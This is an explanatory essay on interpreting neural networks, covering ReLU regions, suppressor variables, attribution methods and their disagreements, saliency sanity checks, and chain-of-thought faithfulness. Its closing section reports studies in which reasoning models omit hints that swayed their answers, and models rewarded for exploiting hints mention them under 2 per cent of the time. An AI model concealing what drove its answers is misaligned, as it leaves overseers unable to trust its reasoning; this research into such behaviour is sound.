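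An inactive unit, like the one behind the zero in the first row, can still matter. Suppose $y$ is a credit score and the applicant with the input (1, 3) asks why it is so low. A good answer is that $x_1$ was below 2, so the first unit added no points. This answer also requires both the input and the numbers inside the network: the value of $x_1$, the threshold of 2, and the 5 points that each unit of $x_1$ above 2 would have earned.

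### A different linear function in each region

ReLU works like a switch: a unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Two switches have four combinations, and each gives the small network a different formula:

$$y = \begin{cases} 5x_1 + x_2 - 10 & \text{if } x_1 > 2 \text{ and } x_2 > 0 \\ 5x_1 - 10 & \text{if } x_1 > 2 \text{ and } x_2 \le 0 \\ x_2 & \text{if } x_1 \le 2 \text{ and } x_2 > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 \le 2 \text{ and } x_2 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

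Each formula is linear, apart from a constant, and applies throughout one region of the possible inputs. The inputs (1, 3) and (4, 1) lie in different regions.

Every ReLU network works this way, whatever its size. As *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) explains, each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region with flat sides, and the network is a single linear function, plus a constant, inside it. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive that function exactly. For a network with two hidden layers, the effective weights from the input to the output are

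$$\tilde{w} = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ hold the trained weights. The matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ have a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, so they depend on the input. The two-unit network has one hidden layer, so it has only one $D$. For the input (1, 3), $D$ removes the first unit, and the effective weights are (0, 1). For the input (4, 1), $D$ removes neither unit, and the effective weights are (5, 1).

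The trained weights fix the set of linear functions that the network can apply, and the input selects one of them. The weights therefore determine the possible reasons for a prediction, but the actual reason depends on the input.

The set of linear functions can be very large. Six units have 64 on/off patterns in principle, though some may be unattainable, and a six-unit example by Sudjianto and colleagues has 22 regions. They also trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units each on about 7,900 credit records, 80 per cent of a dataset of 9,871 from the scoring company FICO. Each record had 35 input features. The network used 7,423 different linear functions on the training records, nearly one per applicant.

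That number probably overstates the variety of reasons. Neighbouring functions can be very similar, and Sudjianto and colleagues propose merging those that are. They also found that 98 per cent of the regions contained either a single record or only records with the same outcome, and they doubt that the functions in such small regions are reliable. But to explain a refusal from the weights, a bank would still need the applicant's record to find out which function applied.

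Modern language models, which predict the next word of a text, have smoother switches than ReLU. They also compute, for each prompt, how much each word should draw on the others. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze these input-dependent parts at their values for one prompt. The frozen model is linear, so its output is a sum of matrices, each multiplied by the vector for one token (a word or piece of a word). For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", matrices computed this way reproduced the outputs of several models with an error of about one part in a million.

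The close match is not very surprising, because freezing everything non-linear was bound to leave something linear. The matrices are also different for every prompt and don't hold even for slightly different inputs, whereas a ReLU network's linear function holds throughout its region. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, they contain more than nine million numbers per token. Golden found that a few directions in each matrix account for most of its effect, and that some of them correspond to recognisable words, such as "bridge" and "Marin". This makes the matrices easier to study, but each one still applies only to the prompt that produced it.

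### A large weight on an input with no information

The weights of a purely linear model are often misleading, even though the model applies the same function to every input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013).

Their simplest example has two sensors recording a person's brain. The first picks up a signal of interest, $s$, such as whether the person is in one experimental condition or another, together with a strong disturbance, $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

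$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The signal and the disturbance are independent. The best predictor of the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the disturbance and recovers $s$ perfectly. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second sensor's readings alone carry no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input.

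Suppressors can also get the largest weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the two classes differ only in the first channel. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second alone has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the first, which is needed to cancel the noise. The uninformative channel's weight is negative in the first example and positive in the second, but in neither case does the sign mean that the channel goes up or down with the signal.

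Haufe and colleagues worried about how people use such weights in medicine. A surgeon who mistook the weights for a map of where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

Their remedy starts from a distinction between two directions of modelling. A classifier is a backward model, which goes from the measurements to the signal. A forward model goes from the signal to the measurements, and its coefficients show how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the noise left over is uncorrelated with the estimated signal. If $W$ contains the backward weights, the forward coefficients are

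$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is that of the estimated signals. They call each column of $A$ an activation pattern, which has nothing to do with the on/off patterns of ReLU units. With a single signal, the formula reduces to the covariance of each channel with the model's output, divided by the variance of that output.

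For the two sensors, write $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ for the variances of the signal and the disturbance. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model's output is $s$ itself, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, so dividing by this gives (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. The formula also shows that the weights can be read directly as a pattern only when the channels are uncorrelated with each other. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition. Some papers in the field do convert the weights to patterns, including *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, which gives the same reason: a weight may reflect an electrode's importance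 for the task or noise that has to be filtered out.

However, the pattern (1, 0) does not describe the classifier better than the weights (1, −1) do. The classifier subtracts $x_2$, and would work badly if it didn't. Suppose that $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, so the sensors read 6 and 5 and the output is 1. The first sensor contributed 6 to this output and the second took away 5. It is also true that the second sensor's reading is unrelated to the person's condition, but that is a fact about the data, not the computation. The weights are misleading only when people use them to draw conclusions about the data, as people in neuroimaging often have.

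### Attribution scores inherit the problem

An alternative to plotting weights is to use a method that scores each input feature for a particular prediction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how a range of popular explainable AI (XAI) methods treat a suppressor. It uses two features with correlated noise, only the first of which depends on the class, and applies each method to the best possible classifier for the problem.

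Most of the methods assigned some importance to the suppressor whenever the noise was correlated. These included gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, which score features by how the output depends on them, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures how much accuracy drops. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the highest-scoring features doesn't solve the problem. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same weakness experimentally.

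Suppressors also affected counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. In the example by Wilming and colleagues, the smallest change always alters the suppressor as well as the informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may change the model's output but cannot affect the thing the model is meant to predict. With the two sensors, a different heartbeat reading could reverse the classifier's decision without changing what the person was doing.

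A few methods, including the conversion by Haufe and colleagues, gave the suppressor exactly zero importance. These methods all use the statistics of the training data, including the correlations between features, which show that $x_2$ only cancels noise. The other methods mostly use the model and the input being explained, and neither the weights nor the input contains that information.

Whether it is wrong to credit a suppressor depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and by that definition the methods fail. But if an explanation is supposed to be faithful to the computation, crediting $x_2$ is correct, and a method that gave it zero would leave out something the model did. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers remove a feature and measure how much performance drops. Wilming and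 colleagues criticize this test because it also credits the suppressor, which seems unfair, since removing $x_2$ does make the predictions worse. Their stronger point is that people who are told a feature was important will usually assume it is related to the outcome, and a pathologist may then find a familiar pattern in a heatmap.

The definition also has trouble with features that matter only in combination, a case Wilming and colleagues leave for later work. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$:

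$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is positive if $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The third input is a suppressor. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone gives any information about the label, so all three inputs would count as unimportant if importance were defined one feature at a time.

This example combines both difficulties with weights. The best classifier depends on the product $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. The sensitivity of this product is $s_2$ to $x_1$, $s_1$ to $x_2$, and $s_1 - s_2$ to the suppressor, $x_3$. The sensitivity to the suppressor therefore changes from case to case. It is zero when the two signals are equal, and it can be larger in magnitude than either of the others when the signals have opposite signs.

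Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around the case being explained, then applies a version of Haufe's conversion to it, using nearby training examples. In their worked example it gives $x_3$ a score of zero everywhere, and it did better than the other methods they tried on synthetic images with known answers. The conversion uses the local model's output rather than the true label, because using the label would explain the task instead of the model. The method needs enough training data near the case being explained, which outsiders checking someone else's network may not have.

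Using the input can also go wrong in the opposite way. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it didn't appear at all. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated which animal was shown.

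Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, including in the networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for 3 per cent at most. A simple edge-detecting filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

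Some of that credit may have been correct, since the networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on photographs that had none and 0.87 on a test set in which half the photographs had one, so the watermark probably had some effect on them. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the scores, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it counted alike. Still, the maps were nearly the same for networks that had learned very different things, so they are not much use for finding out what a particular network did with a particular image. A plot of the weights is not much use for this either, because it is the same for every image.

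### Knowing a program and knowing a run

The gap between weights and predictions is one case of a more general gap between kinds of knowledge about a computer program. The philosophy of science paper *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the data and hardware used.

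Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. Someone could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know why one night's data are corrupt, because the cause isn't in either.

Creel's main concern with runs is errors that come from hardware or unexpected data, so the fit with neural networks isn't exact. But the two-unit network shows the same independence. Its formula is completely known, yet no one can tell from the formula alone that $x_2$ produced all of a particular output. Conversely, someone who traced only the input (1, 3) would see the network copy $x_2$ to the output but wouldn't know what happens when $x_1$ is above 2. Creel makes this objection to definitions of transparency that require a person to follow only one path from input to output,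 because that path might be unusually easy, such as when an input immediately produces an error message.

Creel also argues that someone with a large network's weights and an image could in principle follow the responses of thousands of neurons to the final label, and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A complete record of a run therefore doesn't explain the prediction, at least when the record is too long for anyone to take in.

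### When the weights and the input are enough

In a small model, the record of the calculation can be short enough to serve as the explanation, which is the best reason to think that the case against weights is more limited than it seems. In a linear model without a constant, each input is multiplied by its weight, and these products add up exactly to the output. Anyone can check them. Researchers who study brain scans have long displayed either a linear classifier's weights or these products, according to Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2018), who nevertheless consider this unfeasible for deep networks.

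Suppose a lender's model has four inputs, and an applicant can see that income added 30 points, savings added 10, and two missed payments took away 25 each. A separate explanation seems to have nothing to add except the reasons for choosing the model. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues accept linear regression and decision trees as reasonably transparent for this reason. A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, is even easier to understand. Such cases also fit Zachary Lipton's definition of a "simulatable" model, which Creel discusses. Given the input and the model's parameters, a person must be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

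Some researchers extend the argument to deep networks. For a given input, a ReLU network reduces to a single linear function. Linear functions are easy to interpret, so *SpecXAI* (2023) describes the network as "effectively" interpretable for that input. Montavon and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks without biases, multiplying each input feature by its weight in that function gives scores that sum exactly to the output.

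This is a good argument, and the two-unit network supports it, since the table explained both outputs using only the weights, the biases and the inputs. But even there the biases cause a small problem. On (4, 1) the formula is $5x_1 + x_2 - 10$, so $x_1$ contributes 20, $x_2$ contributes 1, and the −10 comes from neither. The linear formula by itself doesn't determine which input to attribute the −10 to, though $x_1$ seems natural because the −10 comes from the threshold that $x_1$ had to pass. In a network with many layers, each constant may depend on thousands of thresholds that involve all the inputs at once.

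The argument also depends on the model having only a few inputs that mean something to people. A list of contributions from income and savings explains a prediction, but a list from 150,000 pixel values does not, even if the contributions add up perfectly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues raise a related worry that the inputs to simple models are often heavily processed, which can make a prediction hard to understand even when the model is a simple sum. They also warn that a zero weight on a brain region doesn't mean Alzheimer's disease leaves that region unaffected, since a diagnostic model may need only a few regions to reach its best accuracy.

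The two-unit example proves that the weights alone can't explain an individual prediction whenever the reasons for the prediction vary with the input. It doesn't prove that the weights are irrelevant, or that accounting for the computation takes more than the weights and the input. The activations alone wouldn't be enough either. If you knew only that $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$ on the input (4, 1), you might guess that the first unit mattered twice as much as the second, when it actually mattered ten times as much. The suppressor example proves that even a correct account of the computation, using both the weights and the input, doesn't show which inputs carry information about the outcome.

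Weights alone can also answer some questions about every prediction. In the two-unit network, no path from an input to the output has a negative weight, so raising $x_1$ or $x_2$ can never lower $y$. If $y$ were a credit score, the bank could rule out "your $x_2$ was too high" as a reason for any low score without looking at any applications. Sudjianto and colleagues use the same idea on larger networks. If a feature's effective weight has the same sign in all the regions they examine, they conclude that the feature pushes the prediction in one direction throughout. If the sign varies, the feature's effect depends on the case.

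## How is an individual prediction explained, and is the explanation true of the network?

The usual way to explain a single prediction is attribution, but the dozens of attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction. The two-unit network is small enough to show why. On the input (4, 1), its hidden units contributed 10 and 1 to the output of 11.

### Scores from the gradient

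The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay the same. Sensitivity analysis, one of the simplest methods, squares it:

$$R_i = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

At (4, 1) the gradient equals the effective weights, (5, 1), so the scores are 25 and 1. They don't add up to 11 because they describe how the output would change, not how the inputs produced it. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis shows which pixels, if changed, would make an image more or less of a car to the network, but not which pixels led the network to detect a car.

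Gradient times input is an attempt at the second question. It gives a feature a high score only if the feature is present and the network reacts to it:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

On (4, 1) the scores are 20 and 1, which is 10 too many in total, because the method ignores the threshold.

Gradients can also miss a feature completely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, even though it is the network's only input.

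### Dividing up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. If $R_k$ is the score of a unit $k$, and $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the share of it that goes back to unit $j$ in the layer before, then

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The first equation is the conservation rule, which Montavon and colleagues compare to the law that the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Because of this rule, the scores of the input features add up to the output. In the two-unit network, the output of 11 splits into 10 for the first hidden unit and 1 for the second. Only $x_1$ feeds the first unit and only $x_2$ feeds the second, so $x_1$ gets a score of 10 and $x_2$ gets a score of 1.

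The conservation rule doesn't determine how to split a score when a unit has several inputs, so LRP needs a further rule, of which there are many versions. One difficulty is how to treat the bias. Suppose the rule treats it as another input and splits each score in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum. The first hidden unit's sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so $x_1$ gets 4/2 of the 10 points, which is 20, and the bias gets −10. Gradient times input gave $x_1$ the same score.

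Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which explains the difference between the output on the actual input $x$ and the output on a baseline $x'$. The baseline stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

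With a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1$ goes from 0 to 4. Its gradient is 0 up to the threshold of 2 and 5 after that, so the average is 2.5. Multiplying by the change of 4 gives a score of 10. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so its score is 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which here is 11 − 0. This property is called completeness.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs and gains among several people, switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time. The order matters, so the method averages over all $n!$ orderings of the $n$ features:

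$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big) \Big]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the ordering $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The output starts at 0. Switching $x_1$ adds 10 and switching $x_2$ adds 1, whichever switches first, so their scores are 10 and 1. SHAP is a popular family of methods that estimate Shapley values.

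Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't interact. They disagree on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, so only it affects the output. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output stays at zero until both have switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They object more to the amount of computation Shapley values require, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orderings and a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 runs.

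### Choosing what to compare with

Scores measured against a baseline depend on which baseline is chosen. If the comparison is with an applicant at (3, 0), whose output is 5, then integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $x_1$ 5 points instead of 10. Both 5 and 10 are correct, but they are measured from different baselines. With a black baseline image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. A black cat's fur would score zero, however much it helped the network to recognise a cat.

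Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes two common choices. One fills in absent features from a reference distribution, regardless of the other features, while the other uses values that are likely given the features that are present. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but every applicant spends exactly what they earn. The first method gives spending a score of zero, while the second gives it half the credit because an applicant's spending reveals their income. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependence between features can make explanations disagree even when the model has no interactions, and looks for regions of the data in which they agree.

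LIME avoids a distant baseline by staying near the input. It makes many slightly altered copies $z$ of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the results. In the version used by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the simple model is linear, and its weights $w$ are the scores:

$$\min_{w,\, b} \; \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ \big( f(z) - w \cdot z - b \big)^2 \Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

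If the alterations are small and the penalty $\lambda$ is negligible, the scores on (4, 1) are 5 and 1, the same as the gradient. If some of the copies have $x_1$ below 2, where the network ignores it, the score for $x_1$ falls below 5. The scores therefore depend on how far from the input still counts as "near".

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 25 | 1 | How sensitive is the output to a small change in the feature? |
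| LIME, small alterations | 5 | 1 | Which linear formula imitates the network near this input? |
| Gradient times input | 20 | 1 | Is the feature present, and does the network react to it? |
| LRP, no share for the threshold | 10 | 1 | How much of the output flows back to the feature? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 10 | 1 | How much does the feature add as all the features grow together from the baseline? |
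| Shapley values, zero baseline | 10 | 1 | How much does switching the feature on add, averaged over all orderings? |

The methods also differ in how much of the network they take into account. Sundararajan and colleagues want to explain how the output depends on the input, so they criticise LRP because it can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. But these networks may compute the output in different ways, and someone who wants to know how it was computed might want the scores to differ. Integrated gradients can be faithful to how the output depends on the input, but it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same dependence.

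### How often do explanations disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, since they knew the scales weren't comparable.

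Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods by these standards. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. On photographs, the results depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, both scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. In 86 per cent of their responses, practitioners who had to choose between conflicting explanations either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

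More recent evidence shows that the same method can explain two models differently even when their predictions match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between the SHAP feature rankings of models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model's explanation puts prior convictions first and the linear model's puts age first.

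This second kind of disagreement can arise even when SHAP works correctly, because two models can make the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Each explanation describes only one of several models that would have done equally well, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the reason the defendant is dangerous.

When methods disagree about one model, Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind their scores, including the baseline and how they altered the input. This would clear up many apparent contradictions, but the practitioners Krishna and colleagues studied would still have to know which question they wanted to ask.

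### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

A faithful explanation should at least change if the network is replaced with a different one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, gradually destroying everything the network had learned.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to score broad regions of the image. But the heatmaps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when all the weights were random. This method sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, which makes the heatmaps look cleaner. Its heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

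In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several layers were randomised, people could still make out the shape of a bird in the heatmaps, because both methods multiply by the input. However, randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores. The correlation with the original heatmap stayed high if only the size of the scores counted, but if their signs counted too, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the last layers were random. The result therefore depends on whether the heatmap uses different colours for evidence for and against the label. A later replication, *Investigating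 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a heatmap might highlight it for a random network as well as for a trained one, where it is the right answer. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a heatmap should depend on the network, but they suspect that the test,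 done properly, is so easy that bad methods pass it too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the test favours noisy methods, such as the gradient. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score for sensitivity to it, because its heatmaps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Second, randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

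Binder and colleagues also ran occlusion tests, in which they blurred the parts of an image that an explanation method scored highest and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on these tests than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This almost reverses the ranking from the sanity checks. But as Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out earlier, the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

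I would not use either test to rank methods. But the objection about intact early layers can't explain why guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues also cite other researchers who showed mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Its heatmaps can depend on the network, as its success on the espresso shows, but they can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing useful, as they did with the digits.

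### What a score can't guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a feature's positive attribution score doesn't reliably show that a slightly higher value would have helped. For example, if an applicant's income has a score of +10, a slightly higher income might not have helped.

The methods in this family are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. They are also linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own.

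Two models with one input can give it the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Let the input $x$ be 4 and the baseline 0. The first model computes $2.5x$, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 10. The second model's output rises from 0 to 12 at $x = 3$ and then falls by 2 for every further unit, so it also reaches 10 at $x = 4$. By completeness, both must give $x$ a score of 10, but a small increase in $x$ from 4 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

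Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any local behaviour that someone might want to tell apart. They imagine a user who looks at the score and decides between two possibilities, such as that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The specificity of the user's rule is the probability of a correct decision when the first possibility is true, in the worst case over all such models. Its sensitivity is the same for the second possibility. For every rule,

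$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves equality, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not increase the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output.

The proof makes three assumptions. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The user cannot rule out models that behave in any given way near the input and follow a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the last assumption. Linear models don't, and the scores are reliable for them.

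Like the theorem about feature visualisations by Geirhos and colleagues, this result concerns the worst case, and explanations of trained networks might be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature, and whether they showed if the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

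The theorems don't rule out every useful method. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. This is slow if the user needs a guarantee that covers many features at once. In an example by Bilodeau and colleagues, checking whether a model reacts to ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 runs. But a bank needs only one run to find out whether another £1,000 of income would have changed a particular decision.

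The theorems also don't prove that the scores are false. In both one-input models, $x$ accounts for a difference of 10 from the baseline. The scores mislead when people use them to judge the effect of small changes, which is probably what most applicants want to know.

### Reasons that a separate network writes

Attribution scores are at least calculated from the network, but a written reason may not be. The generator behind the bird sentences learned to imitate sentences written by people. Hendricks and colleagues note that these people were describing the birds, not explaining why each one belonged to its species.

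The classifier's answer can also affect which features the generator describes. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of a generator that mistakes a red eye for a red eyebrow. If it is given the classifier's answer, and that answer is a species with red eyes, it is more likely to write "red eye". This improves the description when the classifier is right, but a wrong answer could lead the generator to add a feature of the wrong species, and the sentence would then support the mistake.

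### Reasons that a language model writes before it answers

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before it answers. There is more reason to think this text is faithful than the bird sentences, because the model reads what it has written as it continues. The steps may therefore, but don't necessarily, form part of the computation that leads to the answer.

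Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that for a chain of thought to be faithful, the answer must depend on its steps, and the steps must not leave out any critical cause. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't a strict requirement. If a model reasons badly, an accurate description of its reasoning will also be unsound.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention what influences their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion that a particular answer was correct, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer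 than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was complete. When the models were rewarded in training for exploiting hints, they learned to use them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found much more variation: the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type mattered more than model size. Acknowledgement rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) or came from the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

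Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

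These percentages are less exact than they look. Young found that three ways of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to generate arguments for answer C, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The written steps would be true but incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. People often read a chain of thought to learn everything that mattered to the answer, and the test does show that they can't rely on it for that.

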